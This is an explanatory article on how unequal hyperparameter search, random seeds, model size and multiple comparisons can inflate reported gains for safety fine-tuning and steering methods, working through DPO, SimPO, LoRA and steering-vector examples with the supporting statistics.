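# Hyperparameter search and model size in evaluations of safety fine-tuning and steering methods

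## How the amount of tuning can create an apparent gain

A language model is a neural network that generates text. Developers use many methods to make these models safer, such as training them to refuse requests for help with crime. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with an older or simpler one, called a baseline. They report how much better the new method scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. A common measure is the harmful-response rate, which is the share of answers to unsafe prompts that a judge, often another language model, marks as harmful.

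Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that the researcher chooses and the model does not learn from data. A good method can perform badly if these are chosen poorly. The size of a reported gain therefore depends partly on how many settings the researcher tried for the new method and for the baseline, and the new method can score higher because it was tuned more.

### Fine-tuning and steering

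Fine-tuning continues a trained model's training on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

The setting that matters most in fine-tuning is usually the learning rate. Training proceeds in steps, and in the simplest case each step follows the rule

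new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the error on the training examples rises fastest, and the learning rate, η, sets how far each step moves the weights in the opposite direction. Training can collapse if η is too large, because the steps overshoot, and the weights barely change if it is too small. Other hyperparameters are the batch size (the number of examples used in each step), the number of epochs (passes through the data) and, in DPO, β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

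Many researchers save computing time with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, write the output of one layer under LoRA as

h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

Here x is the layer's input, W is the original weight matrix, and A and B are the two added matrices. The rank r is the length of their short side, and α scales their contribution. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000. Rank and α are two more settings to choose.

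Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes while the model reads and writes. The researcher first finds a steering vector v, a direction that goes with some behaviour. One way is to take the average activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts that it answers. During generation, the activation h at a chosen layer then becomes

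h + s × v

where s is the steering strength. Layer and strength are the main hyperparameters. A weak push may change nothing, and a very strong one can reduce the model's answers to repetitive or broken text. Steering needs no further training of the weights, so a single try is cheap, though a model with 32 layers and ten candidate strengths already offers 320 combinations.

### How a search works

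A configuration is one full set of hyperparameter values. In a search, researchers try different configurations and score each on a validation set, which is a group of examples reserved for this choice. They keep the configuration with the best validation score and report its score on a test set, whose examples played no part in the choice. The search budget is the number of configurations they try or the computing time they use.

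Researchers can pick configurations from a regular grid, draw them at random from a range, or use an algorithm that chooses each new one based on earlier results. They can also adjust settings by hand. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) calls this the least reproducible option, because different people make different decisions after each experiment. Or they can skip the search and use default settings from an earlier paper or a software library.

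New methods often get more tuning than their baselines. In "A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO", Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe it as common practice to run a grid search for a new method and compare its best variant with a baseline that has one fixed configuration.

### Real gains and lucky scores

A longer search raises the best score for two reasons, and they call for different remedies.

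Some configurations work better than others, and a larger search finds better ones. An improvement found this way is real and will survive a retest, but crediting it to the method is a mistake when the same tuning might have improved the baseline just as much.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) made this problem widely known in machine learning. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to produce images by competing with a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. The paper compared seven of the many GAN variants proposed by then on four image datasets, using the same basic architecture for nearly all of them and trying 100 random configurations per variant on each dataset. Most variants could reach similar scores with enough search, and a "bad" variant with a large search budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. None consistently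 beat an early version of the method. Variants still differed on individual datasets, but the best one on one dataset could be the worst on another. The variant called WGAN GP had the best result of the seven on celebrity faces (30.0, on a measure where lower is better) and the worst on handwritten digits (20.3, against 6.7 for the leader).

Lee and colleagues found much the same in language model fine-tuning. Of the 64 papers they reviewed on improved versions of LoRA, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They then tuned nine of these versions and plain LoRA on equal terms. Their results for one small model, Gemma-3-1B, on mathematics problems show how a fixed learning rate can make one method look better than another. PiSSA is a version of LoRA that starts the two added matrices from the principal components of the original weights. The figures are percentages of correct answers,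 averaged over three training runs at a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

PiSSA looks 3.1 points better at a learning rate of 0.0002 and 4.3 points worse at 0.0011. The methods' peak scores across the whole range, shown in the table, differ by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. The best rates differ because the methods start training from different weights. According to classical theory, the best learning rate falls as the error surface becomes more sharply curved. On another small model, Lee and colleagues measured roughly ten times the curvature at PiSSA's starting point and found a best rate ten times lower.

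In their experiments at a fixed rank, tuned methods scored within one or two percentage points of each other. None of the tasks measured safety, and the largest model had 13 billion weights, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety training. Tuning also does not explain every gain. They mention a version of LoRA, LoRA-One, whose developers reported an advantage of about 2% after a broad search of learning rates.

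The other reason is luck. A score depends partly on chance, so a researcher who keeps the highest of many scores tends to keep one that chance has pushed up, and it will usually be lower on a retest.

Chance affects safety scores a good deal. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned the same models on the same harmless data with identical settings, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-weight Llama model complied with 73% of the benchmark's 440 unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. If those runs had also differed in learning rate, a researcher could easily have attributed the nine-point difference to the learning rate. The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty. If the 440 prompts are treated as a random sample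 of unsafe requests, a rate of 75% has a standard error of about two points.

Statisticians call the upward bias in a selected score the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured it in searches over prompts and similar settings, with eleven open models answering questions in mathematics and law. When they chose the top candidate and reported its score on the same questions, the score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Only part of this gap is due to luck, because the reference value weights all the shortlisted candidates almost equally and the winner really is better than the average candidate. To estimate the luck more closely, they also picked the winner on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged over ten random splits. Those scores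 were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the same-question scores. Even this difference may slightly overstate the luck, because a choice based on half the questions is less informed.

A separate test set removes the effect of luck with the validation examples, but not luck with the random seed. A model from a lucky training run may really be safer, and its test score may be accurate, but the next person to train with the same settings should expect a worse result. Testing a claim about one finished model requires new prompts, and testing a claim about a method also requires new training runs.

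### A worked example

Suppose that two methods are equally good, and that the scores of randomly chosen configurations of each follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 3 points. That spread is plausible. In their widest case, Fraser and colleagues saw a nine-point range among five seeds. The expected range of five normal draws is 2.33 standard deviations, so a nine-point range would correspond to a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

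A researcher tries the baseline once and the new method 20 times, and reports the best of the 20. On average the baseline scores at the mean. For the new method one needs the expected highest value of n draws, in standard deviations above the mean, which Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, computes from an integral:

E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. For the highest draw to land at x, one of the n draws must fall there, which gives the factors n and φ(x), and the other n − 1 must fall below it, which gives the power of Φ(x). The integral has no simple general solution, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (Gwern) gives numerical values of 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.16 for 40. The approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard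 deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) also gives 1.87 for 20.

With a standard deviation of 3 points, the new method therefore appears about 5.6 points better after 20 tries, although the two methods are equal by construction. The result of retesting the winning configuration would depend on where the spread came from.

| Tries for the new method | Apparent advantage (points) | After retest, spread entirely real | After retest, spread entirely luck | After retest, 64% of variance real |
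|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 4.1 |

If the configurations truly differ and chance plays no part, the best configuration will keep its whole advantage every time the researcher retests it, but the conclusion that the new method is better will still be false. The researcher can find the error by giving the baseline 20 tries as well, after which it too is expected to gain 5.6 points. If instead all configurations are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best configuration's score will on average return to the mean when it is retested with new seeds and new prompts.

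Actual cases lie in between. When the real differences and the chance part both follow normal distributions, the fraction of the advantage that remains after a retest equals the real differences' share of the total variance (the standard deviation squared). The last column assumes a standard deviation of 2.4 points for the real differences and 1.8 for chance, which combine to 3. The real differences therefore account for 2.4² / 3², or 64%, of the variance. Of the apparent 5.6 points, 3.6 remain after a retest, and giving the baseline the same search would remove those too.

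The advantage grows quickly at first and then slowly. The first five tries add 3.5 points and the next 35 add only another 3.0, so a baseline with a single try is at a far greater disadvantage than one with a modest search. A false win is also close to certain. All 21 scores in the example come from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and only one belongs to the baseline. The new method will therefore come out ahead in 20 of 21 such comparisons on average, for any distribution without ties.

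### The expected best score after n tries

Actual scores rarely follow a neat bell curve. Dodge and colleagues gave a formula that works directly from the scores of a completed random search. It estimates the best validation score that a researcher should expect after n tries:

E(best of n) = Σ v × [ P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ]

V is the validation score of one randomly chosen configuration, and Σ sums over the scores v that the search produced. P(V ≤ v) is the share of observed scores at or below v, and P(V < v) is the share strictly below it. The first share raised to the power n is the chance that all n tries score at or below v. Subtracting the chance that they all score strictly below v leaves the chance that the best try scores exactly v. The formula is thus an average of the observed scores weighted by these chances, and a larger n shifts the weight towards the higher scores.

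Take a made-up search with five configurations, in which the model refused 62, 66, 70, 71 and 76% of unsafe prompts.

| Score v | Share at or below v | Share below v | Weight for n = 2 | Weight for n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.000 |
| 66 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| 70 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.068 |
| 71 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.250 |
| 76 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.672 |

For two tries, for example, the score of 76 has a weight of 1.0² − 0.8² = 0.36. The weighted sum of the scores is 69.0 for one try (the plain average), 71.6 for two and 74.2 for five. Comparing one try with five would therefore show a gain of 5.2 points even if both results came from the same method.

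The estimate for five tries is below 76, the best score seen, because the formula draws from the five observed scores with replacement, and five draws have a 33% chance of missing the top one. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this makes the estimate too low on average for any budget above one try, and derived an unbiased version that draws without replacement. In the example, it gives 72.3 for two tries and 76 for five. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared the estimators and kept the original, because the unbiased version varied more from one search to the next. In a test with two text classifiers, the unbiased version also led to the wrong conclusion about which was better more often than the original did. That test used the full budget, where the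 unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, which is the figure papers usually report.

The formula gives a curve for each method when plotted against n, and two such curves can cross. Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran 50 random configurations each of logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a small neural network to classify film reviews by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten tries, but the neural network did better with more. They also estimated how many tries it would take to reach the scores published in an earlier paper on a reasoning task. A simple word-overlap baseline needed an expected 2 tries, while the paper's proposed model needed 20. Readers can rarely check how much search produced a result. Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues sampled, 74% gave at least some of the best settings,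 but only 10% stated the number of tries.

The formula requires independent random draws, so it does not suit hand-tuned settings. Its result also depends on the search range. Including many poor values lowers the curve, and researchers may have already narrowed the range for a popular method through earlier experience that is not counted as part of the search. Because the formula uses validation scores, it does not separate real gains from luck. The curve is also uncertain when the search is small. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that hold for any distribution of scores, but *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) found that, with 48 tries, distribution-free bands became uninformative beyond a budget of 8.

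### When "best" means two things

All of this assumes that each configuration has one score. Safety methods have at least two, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may also answer fewer ordinary questions correctly or write less fluently. This decline is the capability loss. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of unsafe prompts, and a researcher tries three steering strengths.

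| Strength | Fall in harmful-response rate (points) | Loss of task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1 |
| Medium | 20 | 5 |
| High | 26 | 16 |

Let w be the number of points of safety that the researcher would give up to save one point of accuracy, and let the overall score be the fall in harmful answers minus w times the loss of accuracy. The high strength scores highest at w = 0.5, with 18 points against 17.5 for the medium strength. The medium strength scores highest at w = 1, and the low strength at w = 3. The measurements cannot determine which w is right, and a company that runs a public chatbot could reasonably choose a different value from a laboratory that runs a coding assistant.

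The same ambiguity affects comparisons between methods. When Ahrabian and colleagues tuned three forms of preference training, SimPO had the highest average score from a model that rates answers, while LN-DPO, a modified DPO, drifted least from the starting model. They argued that large drift could damage performance on other tasks, so a reader worried about this might prefer LN-DPO despite its lower score.

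Instead of choosing w, a researcher can limit the loss of accuracy to, say, two points and pick the safest configuration within that limit. In the table, only the low strength meets a two-point limit. A five-point limit also admits the medium strength, which doubles the reported gain in safety. The researcher must make the same decision before using the expected-best formula, because ranking configurations requires a single number for each. If the researcher chooses the weight or the limit after seeing the results, that choice is one more setting searched over, but the count of tries will not include it.

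## Three preference-training losses, each searched over many settings

DPO is popular partly because it seemed to need little tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reported that it matched or beat earlier methods based on reinforcement learning "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". Other researchers have since changed its loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and reported better scores than DPO's. Some of these leads became very small when researchers searched more settings and tuned DPO too.

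### How the losses work

In the older approach, developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving far from a fixed reference model. The reference model is normally a copy of the language model saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. A coefficient β sets the penalty for moving away.

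This trade-off has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. For a prompt x, the ideal model gives answer y the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. Subtracting the rewards cancels Z(x), which is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. Only the two models' probabilities remain, so developers can train on preference pairs without a reward model.

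Let R(y) stand for log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π is the model in training. R(y) measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ( βR(y_w) − βR(y_l) )

This loss becomes small once β times the gap between R(y_w) and R(y_l) is large. A gap of 20 gives an 88% predicted preference for the better answer at β = 0.1, but reaching 88% at β = 0.01 takes a gap of 200. A small β therefore lets the model move far from the reference model before the loss levels off.

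R(y) adds up contributions from every token (a word or piece of a word), so it varies more for long answers. Ahrabian and colleagues divided it by the answer's length in tokens, |y|, to get length-normalised DPO, or LN-DPO:

−log σ( βR(y_w)/|y_w| − βR(y_l)/|y_l| )

Length normalization changes the scale of β. For two answers of 100 tokens each, LN-DPO with β = 2 is identical to DPO with β = 0.02.

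Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also normalised by length, but they dropped the reference model and added a margin, γ:

−log σ( β log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − β log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| − γ )

Here β scales the difference between the answers' average log-probabilities per token. The margin γ is the lead that the better answer needs before the predicted preference passes 50%, so with a larger γ, training pushes the two answers apart for longer. Meng and colleagues found that as γ increased, the model ranked more unseen pairs correctly, but the quality of the answers it wrote rose at first and then fell. The SimPO loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point, but they reported that a small learning rate and varied training data kept the drift modest in practice.

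### A search on safety data

Ahrabian and colleagues compared the three losses on Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. They trained it on SafeRLHF, a set of preference pairs about safety and helpfulness. They tested it on prompts from another such dataset, HH-RLHF, because users also send a released model requests unlike its training data. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. For each loss, they tried combinations of four learning rates, two training lengths (one or three epochs), and the settings specific to that loss.

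| Loss | Values of β | Values of γ | Loss-specific settings | Runs in the full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5, from 0.01 to 0.5 | – | 5 | 40 |
| LN-DPO | 6, from 1.0 to 3.5 | – | 6 | 48 |
| SimPO | 4, from 1.0 to 2.5 | 6, from 0.5 to 1.6 | 24 | 192 |

The researchers ran these experiments on a cluster of 256 GPUs, the processors that most developers use to train language models.

At its best settings, DPO had a mean score of 1.6. LN-DPO scored 0.3% higher and SimPO 2.7% higher, so all three were within 0.05 points of each other. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's. Ahrabian and colleagues then compared the models prompt by prompt, once at each loss's best settings and once at the settings that beat 75% of the others. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model's answer scored higher; the rest were ties.

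| Pairing | At the best settings | At the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO against DPO | 51.1 to 47.5 | 54.3 to 44.3 |
| LN-DPO against DPO | 49.5 to 49.0 | 51.8 to 45.7 |
| SimPO against LN-DPO | 51.1 to 46.4 | 50.1 to 47.3 |

SimPO's lead over DPO grew from 3.6 points to 10, and LN-DPO went from level with DPO to 6 points ahead. Many DPO runs scored below the SFT model they started from.

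The best score matters most to a developer who can run hundreds of configurations, while a team that can run only three needs to know how a typical one performs. The best of n random configurations beats, on average, a share n/(n + 1) of all configurations, so three tries reach the 75th percentile and 40 reach about the 98th. For the small team, the right-hand column is more useful, and DPO looks like a poor choice. For the large developer, the losses are close to interchangeable on this score, so it could reasonably choose between them by training time or answer length. The expected-best formula covers the budgets in between.

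### What the unequal grids change

SimPO's peak is the highest score from 192 runs, while DPO's is the highest from 40. If all the scores were independent draws from one normal distribution, the best of 192 would on average beat the best of 40 by 0.57 standard deviations. A standard deviation of only about 0.08 points among configurations would then produce SimPO's whole lead of 0.04 points. This estimate is rough, because neighbouring points on a grid tend to give similar results, so there are fewer independent tries than runs, but it is enough to make SimPO's first place at the peak doubtful. Ahrabian and colleagues also picked the best configurations by their scores on the test prompts, so luck with those prompts raises every peak, probably SimPO's most.

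SimPO has two settings of its own and DPO has one, so it is fair to search a larger grid for SimPO. The extra runs are then part of the compute needed to use SimPO, and a comparison at equal compute would estimate SimPO's expected best result after 40 runs.

The near-tie between the methods' best results is more reliable than their ranking. SimPO had almost five times as many runs as DPO, yet its best result was less than 3% better. The difference in search size also has little effect on the comparison between LN-DPO and DPO, whose grids had 48 and 40 runs.

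The results at the 75th percentile depend on the range searched, but adding more configurations from the same range does not systematically raise them. DPO's values of β spanned a factor of 50, while SimPO's spanned a factor of 2.5 and were close to values that Meng and colleagues had already recommended. For answers of 100 tokens, LN-DPO's grid is equivalent to 0.01 to 0.035 on DPO's scale, where DPO's own grid had only one value. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO did better at low β, so the values of 0.3 and 0.5 probably lowered its typical score. But a narrower grid might not have solved the problem, because DPO's results also varied more from run to run as β fell. Ahrabian and colleagues recommended β = 0.05 as the best compromise for DPO, but SimPO as the starting point overall.

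All these results come from one language model and one reward model. A reward model trained on other data could score caution or brevity differently. The reward score also rates an answer overall, so it cannot be converted into a harmful-response rate. The choice of language model matters too, because SimPO's rank can reverse between model sizes, as a later comparison of eight training algorithms shows.

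### Eight losses on two sizes of Llama

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight losses, including DPO and SimPO but not LN-DPO, on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. They trained on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preference pairs, and measured helpfulness, not safety. Their main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

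Gorbatovski and colleagues planned to try at least six values of β for each loss, each with four learning rates from 0.0000003 to 0.000001. But they left out the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO on Llama because scores had been falling as the rate fell. For SimPO on the 8B model, they used a single learning rate and fixed γ at half of β, following the advice of SimPO's developers.

Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised ORPO's win rate on the 8B model by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3, even though both already used tuned learning rates. In a comparison using the original versions, this difference would have looked like a weakness of the methods.

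The next table gives length-controlled win rates in percent. The number of configurations follows from the grids for the 8B model.

| Loss | Type | Configurations, 8B | Best, 3B | Best, 8B | Mean of top three, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
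| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

The column headed "Type" shows the difference that mattered most. Let s_w and s_l be the scores that a loss assigns to the better and the worse answer, such as βR(y) in DPO. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between them, as in −log σ(s_w − s_l). A pointwise loss has a separate term for each answer, as in ASFT:

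−log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l)

The pairwise loss is 0.13 both for scores of 3 and 1 and for scores of 1 and −1, but the pointwise loss is 1.36 for the first pair and 0.63 for the second. Pointwise training therefore also shifts the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which doesn't affect which answer ranks higher. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up some of the model's capacity. In their account, a small model on hard data can neither rank the answers nor adjust the score level well, and a large model on easy data can do both, so the two losses give different results in intermediate cases. They reproduced this pattern in very small neural networks trained on artificial data, but the explanation remains a hypothesis for language models.

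On the 8B model, the pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points more than the pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, counting which group is expected to win, and the split into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest gap on each of four measures. On the 3B model, it gave the largest gap on only two of the four, and the best win rates of all eight losses were within 1.1 points of each other. Gorbatovski and colleagues first reported the result in February 2025 from Llama models alone. They later added Mistral 7B, on which every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard. In mathematics tests with a 14B Qwen model, the four pairwise losses averaged 32.3% correct and the four pointwise ones 30.8%, but on the 7B version the two groups' scores overlapped.

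DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO are all pairwise, so their near-tie on Phi-3 fits this result. Among the pairwise methods on the 8B model, ORPO has the highest single win rate but the lowest average over its three best configurations, so the ranking also depends on how one summarises the search.

### Where each study spent its search

Ahrabian and colleagues put most of their runs into the loss that ranked first. Gorbatovski and colleagues spread theirs more widely, using about 15,600 GPU-hours for all their experiments. Their grids for the 8B model were also unequal, with 67 configurations for the four pairwise losses and 112 for the four pointwise ones. The pointwise losses did worse despite the larger search, so extra search cannot explain the pairwise advantage, and equal grids might have made it slightly larger. SimPO scored within a point of the best result with only seven configurations, although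 those seven drew on tuning that its developers had already done.

The range of the search may help explain why SimPO's lead over DPO shrank. On an 8B Llama 3 model, Meng and colleagues had reported leads of 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues found leads of 0.8 and 2.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B, the first of which is about one standard error. Meng and colleagues had warned that earlier papers may have tuned their baselines too little, and they searched four learning rates for every method. But they tried three values of β for DPO, none below 0.01, and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO. In the later study, the best β for DPO was 0.003 on Llama 8B and 0.005 on Mistral, both below that range. The wider search probably explains part of the change, but this is not proven, because the two studies also differed in Llama version and training details.

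Even a careful search can leave out a good value. On Mistral, DPO and IPO both did best at a learning rate of 0.0000003, the value Gorbatovski and colleagues had left out for these losses on Llama.

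## Eight training algorithms compared at four model sizes

Researchers can also avoid unequal tuning by giving every method the same settings. Xiaoyi Li (2026) did this in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which compares eight training algorithms on Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models. In about 240 runs on models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, Li found that the ranking of the algorithms changed with model size.

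The main score in this work is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so it doesn't measure safety. The result is still relevant to safety because developers use several of the same algorithms, including DPO and SimPO, to train models on safety preferences, and testing a new method on a small model takes much less compute than testing it on a large one. If a ranking can reverse between two model sizes in mathematics, a ranking of safety methods from a single size also needs checking at other sizes. The effects in safety training could be larger or smaller than in mathematics.

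Li trained all the models on GSM8K problems for three epochs, with the same optimizer and a learning rate of 0.000001. Li set β to 0.1 for the four preference methods (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO).

### Results at each size

Five of the eight algorithms are offline, meaning they learn from a fixed set of answers. In the other three, which are online, the model writes new answers during training and receives a reward for correct ones. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

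| Algorithm | Type | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Offline | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | Offline | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | Offline | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | Offline | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | Offline | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | Online | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
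| GSPO | Online | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | Online | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

At 1.5B parameters, supervised fine-tuning was the best offline method and SimPO was the worst, 15.7 points behind. At 7B, SimPO was the best offline method, 9.4 points ahead of supervised fine-tuning, which improved on the starting model by only 0.6 points.

SGRPO had the highest score at 1.5B but took about six times as long to train as supervised fine-tuning. Li did not run the online methods at 3B or 7B because each run needs two GPUs, so only five of the eight algorithms have a score at the largest size. CISPO failed almost completely at both sizes where Li tried it. Li used only one configuration per size, so either the algorithm or its settings could be at fault.

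The large differences appeared only on GSM8K, the task the models were trained on. Li also tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, which has harder competition problems. Their GSM8K scores spanned 19.3 points, but their MATH scores all fell between 26.5% and 27.0%. With 5,000 questions, a MATH score at that level has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. On three tests of general reasoning, the average scores of the trained 1.5B models were within 0.5 points of each other.

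### Seeds that changed nothing

Li originally ran most of the offline methods with two or three seeds, and the scores were identical across seeds. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored 51.18% with all three. The cause was a fault in oxRL, the software Li wrote for these experiments.

In offline training, the seed should change the order in which the examples reach the model. oxRL sets that order with PyTorch's DistributedSampler, whose seed defaults to 0 according to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed*. oxRL never passed it the seed of the run. Training started from a finished model and the calculations were deterministic, so runs that differed only in their seed were identical.

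Li fixed the fault and trained all five offline methods at 1.5B again, with three seeds each.

| Method | Original score | Scores after the fix | Mean after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 54.4 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 52.2 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 51.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 49.1 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 38.7 |

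The methods ranked in the same order after the fix, but the original scores for DPO and SimPO were higher than in any of their three reruns. SimPO's original score was 4.8 points above its new mean. Before the fix, the spread between seeds was zero, so a reader would have concluded that these scores were extremely reliable.

The reruns covered only the 1.5B and 3B models. At 3B, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%. At 7B, the paired runs of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SimPO still have identical scores, so each result is effectively from one run. SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO at 7B could easily be chance, because GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which gives each score a standard error of about one point before counting variation between training runs. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is too large to explain this way.

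### Twenty versions of DPO

In a separate test at 1.5B, Li compared plain DPO with 19 other variants of preference training, using five seeds for each. The table shows plain DPO, the three highest-scoring variants and the two lowest-scoring. The standard deviation is across seeds.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
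| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| Plain DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good on average. Li calculated it with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference by its standard error. For ORPO this gives

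t = 4.12 / √(0.60²/5 + 2.27²/5) = 4.12 / 1.05 = 3.9

With so few runs, a t of 3.9 corresponds to p = 0.013. This is below the usual 0.05 threshold, so ORPO's result would be significant if it were the only variant.

But Li made 19 comparisons. When two methods are equal, a threshold of 0.05 produces a false difference in one test out of 20. If all 19 variants were equal to DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two copies of the same reinforcement-learning program, with five seeds each, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031).

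The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/19 = 0.0026. The chance of at least one false difference is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays at or below 5%. Li's 19 tests all use the same five DPO runs, so they are not independent, but the correction does not require independence. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is about five times the corrected threshold, so it does not pass. With the same spread between seeds, ORPO would have needed a lead of a little over six points to pass.

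After the correction, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a less strict method that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, gives the same result. ORPO would need a p-value below 0.0053 to be significant.

ORPO may still be better than DPO. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, and correcting for 19 comparisons widens it to roughly −2 to 10. Because ORPO's lead is the largest of 19, it probably overstates the true difference. A new test of ORPO against DPO alone, with new seeds, would need no correction and would give a much more reliable estimate.

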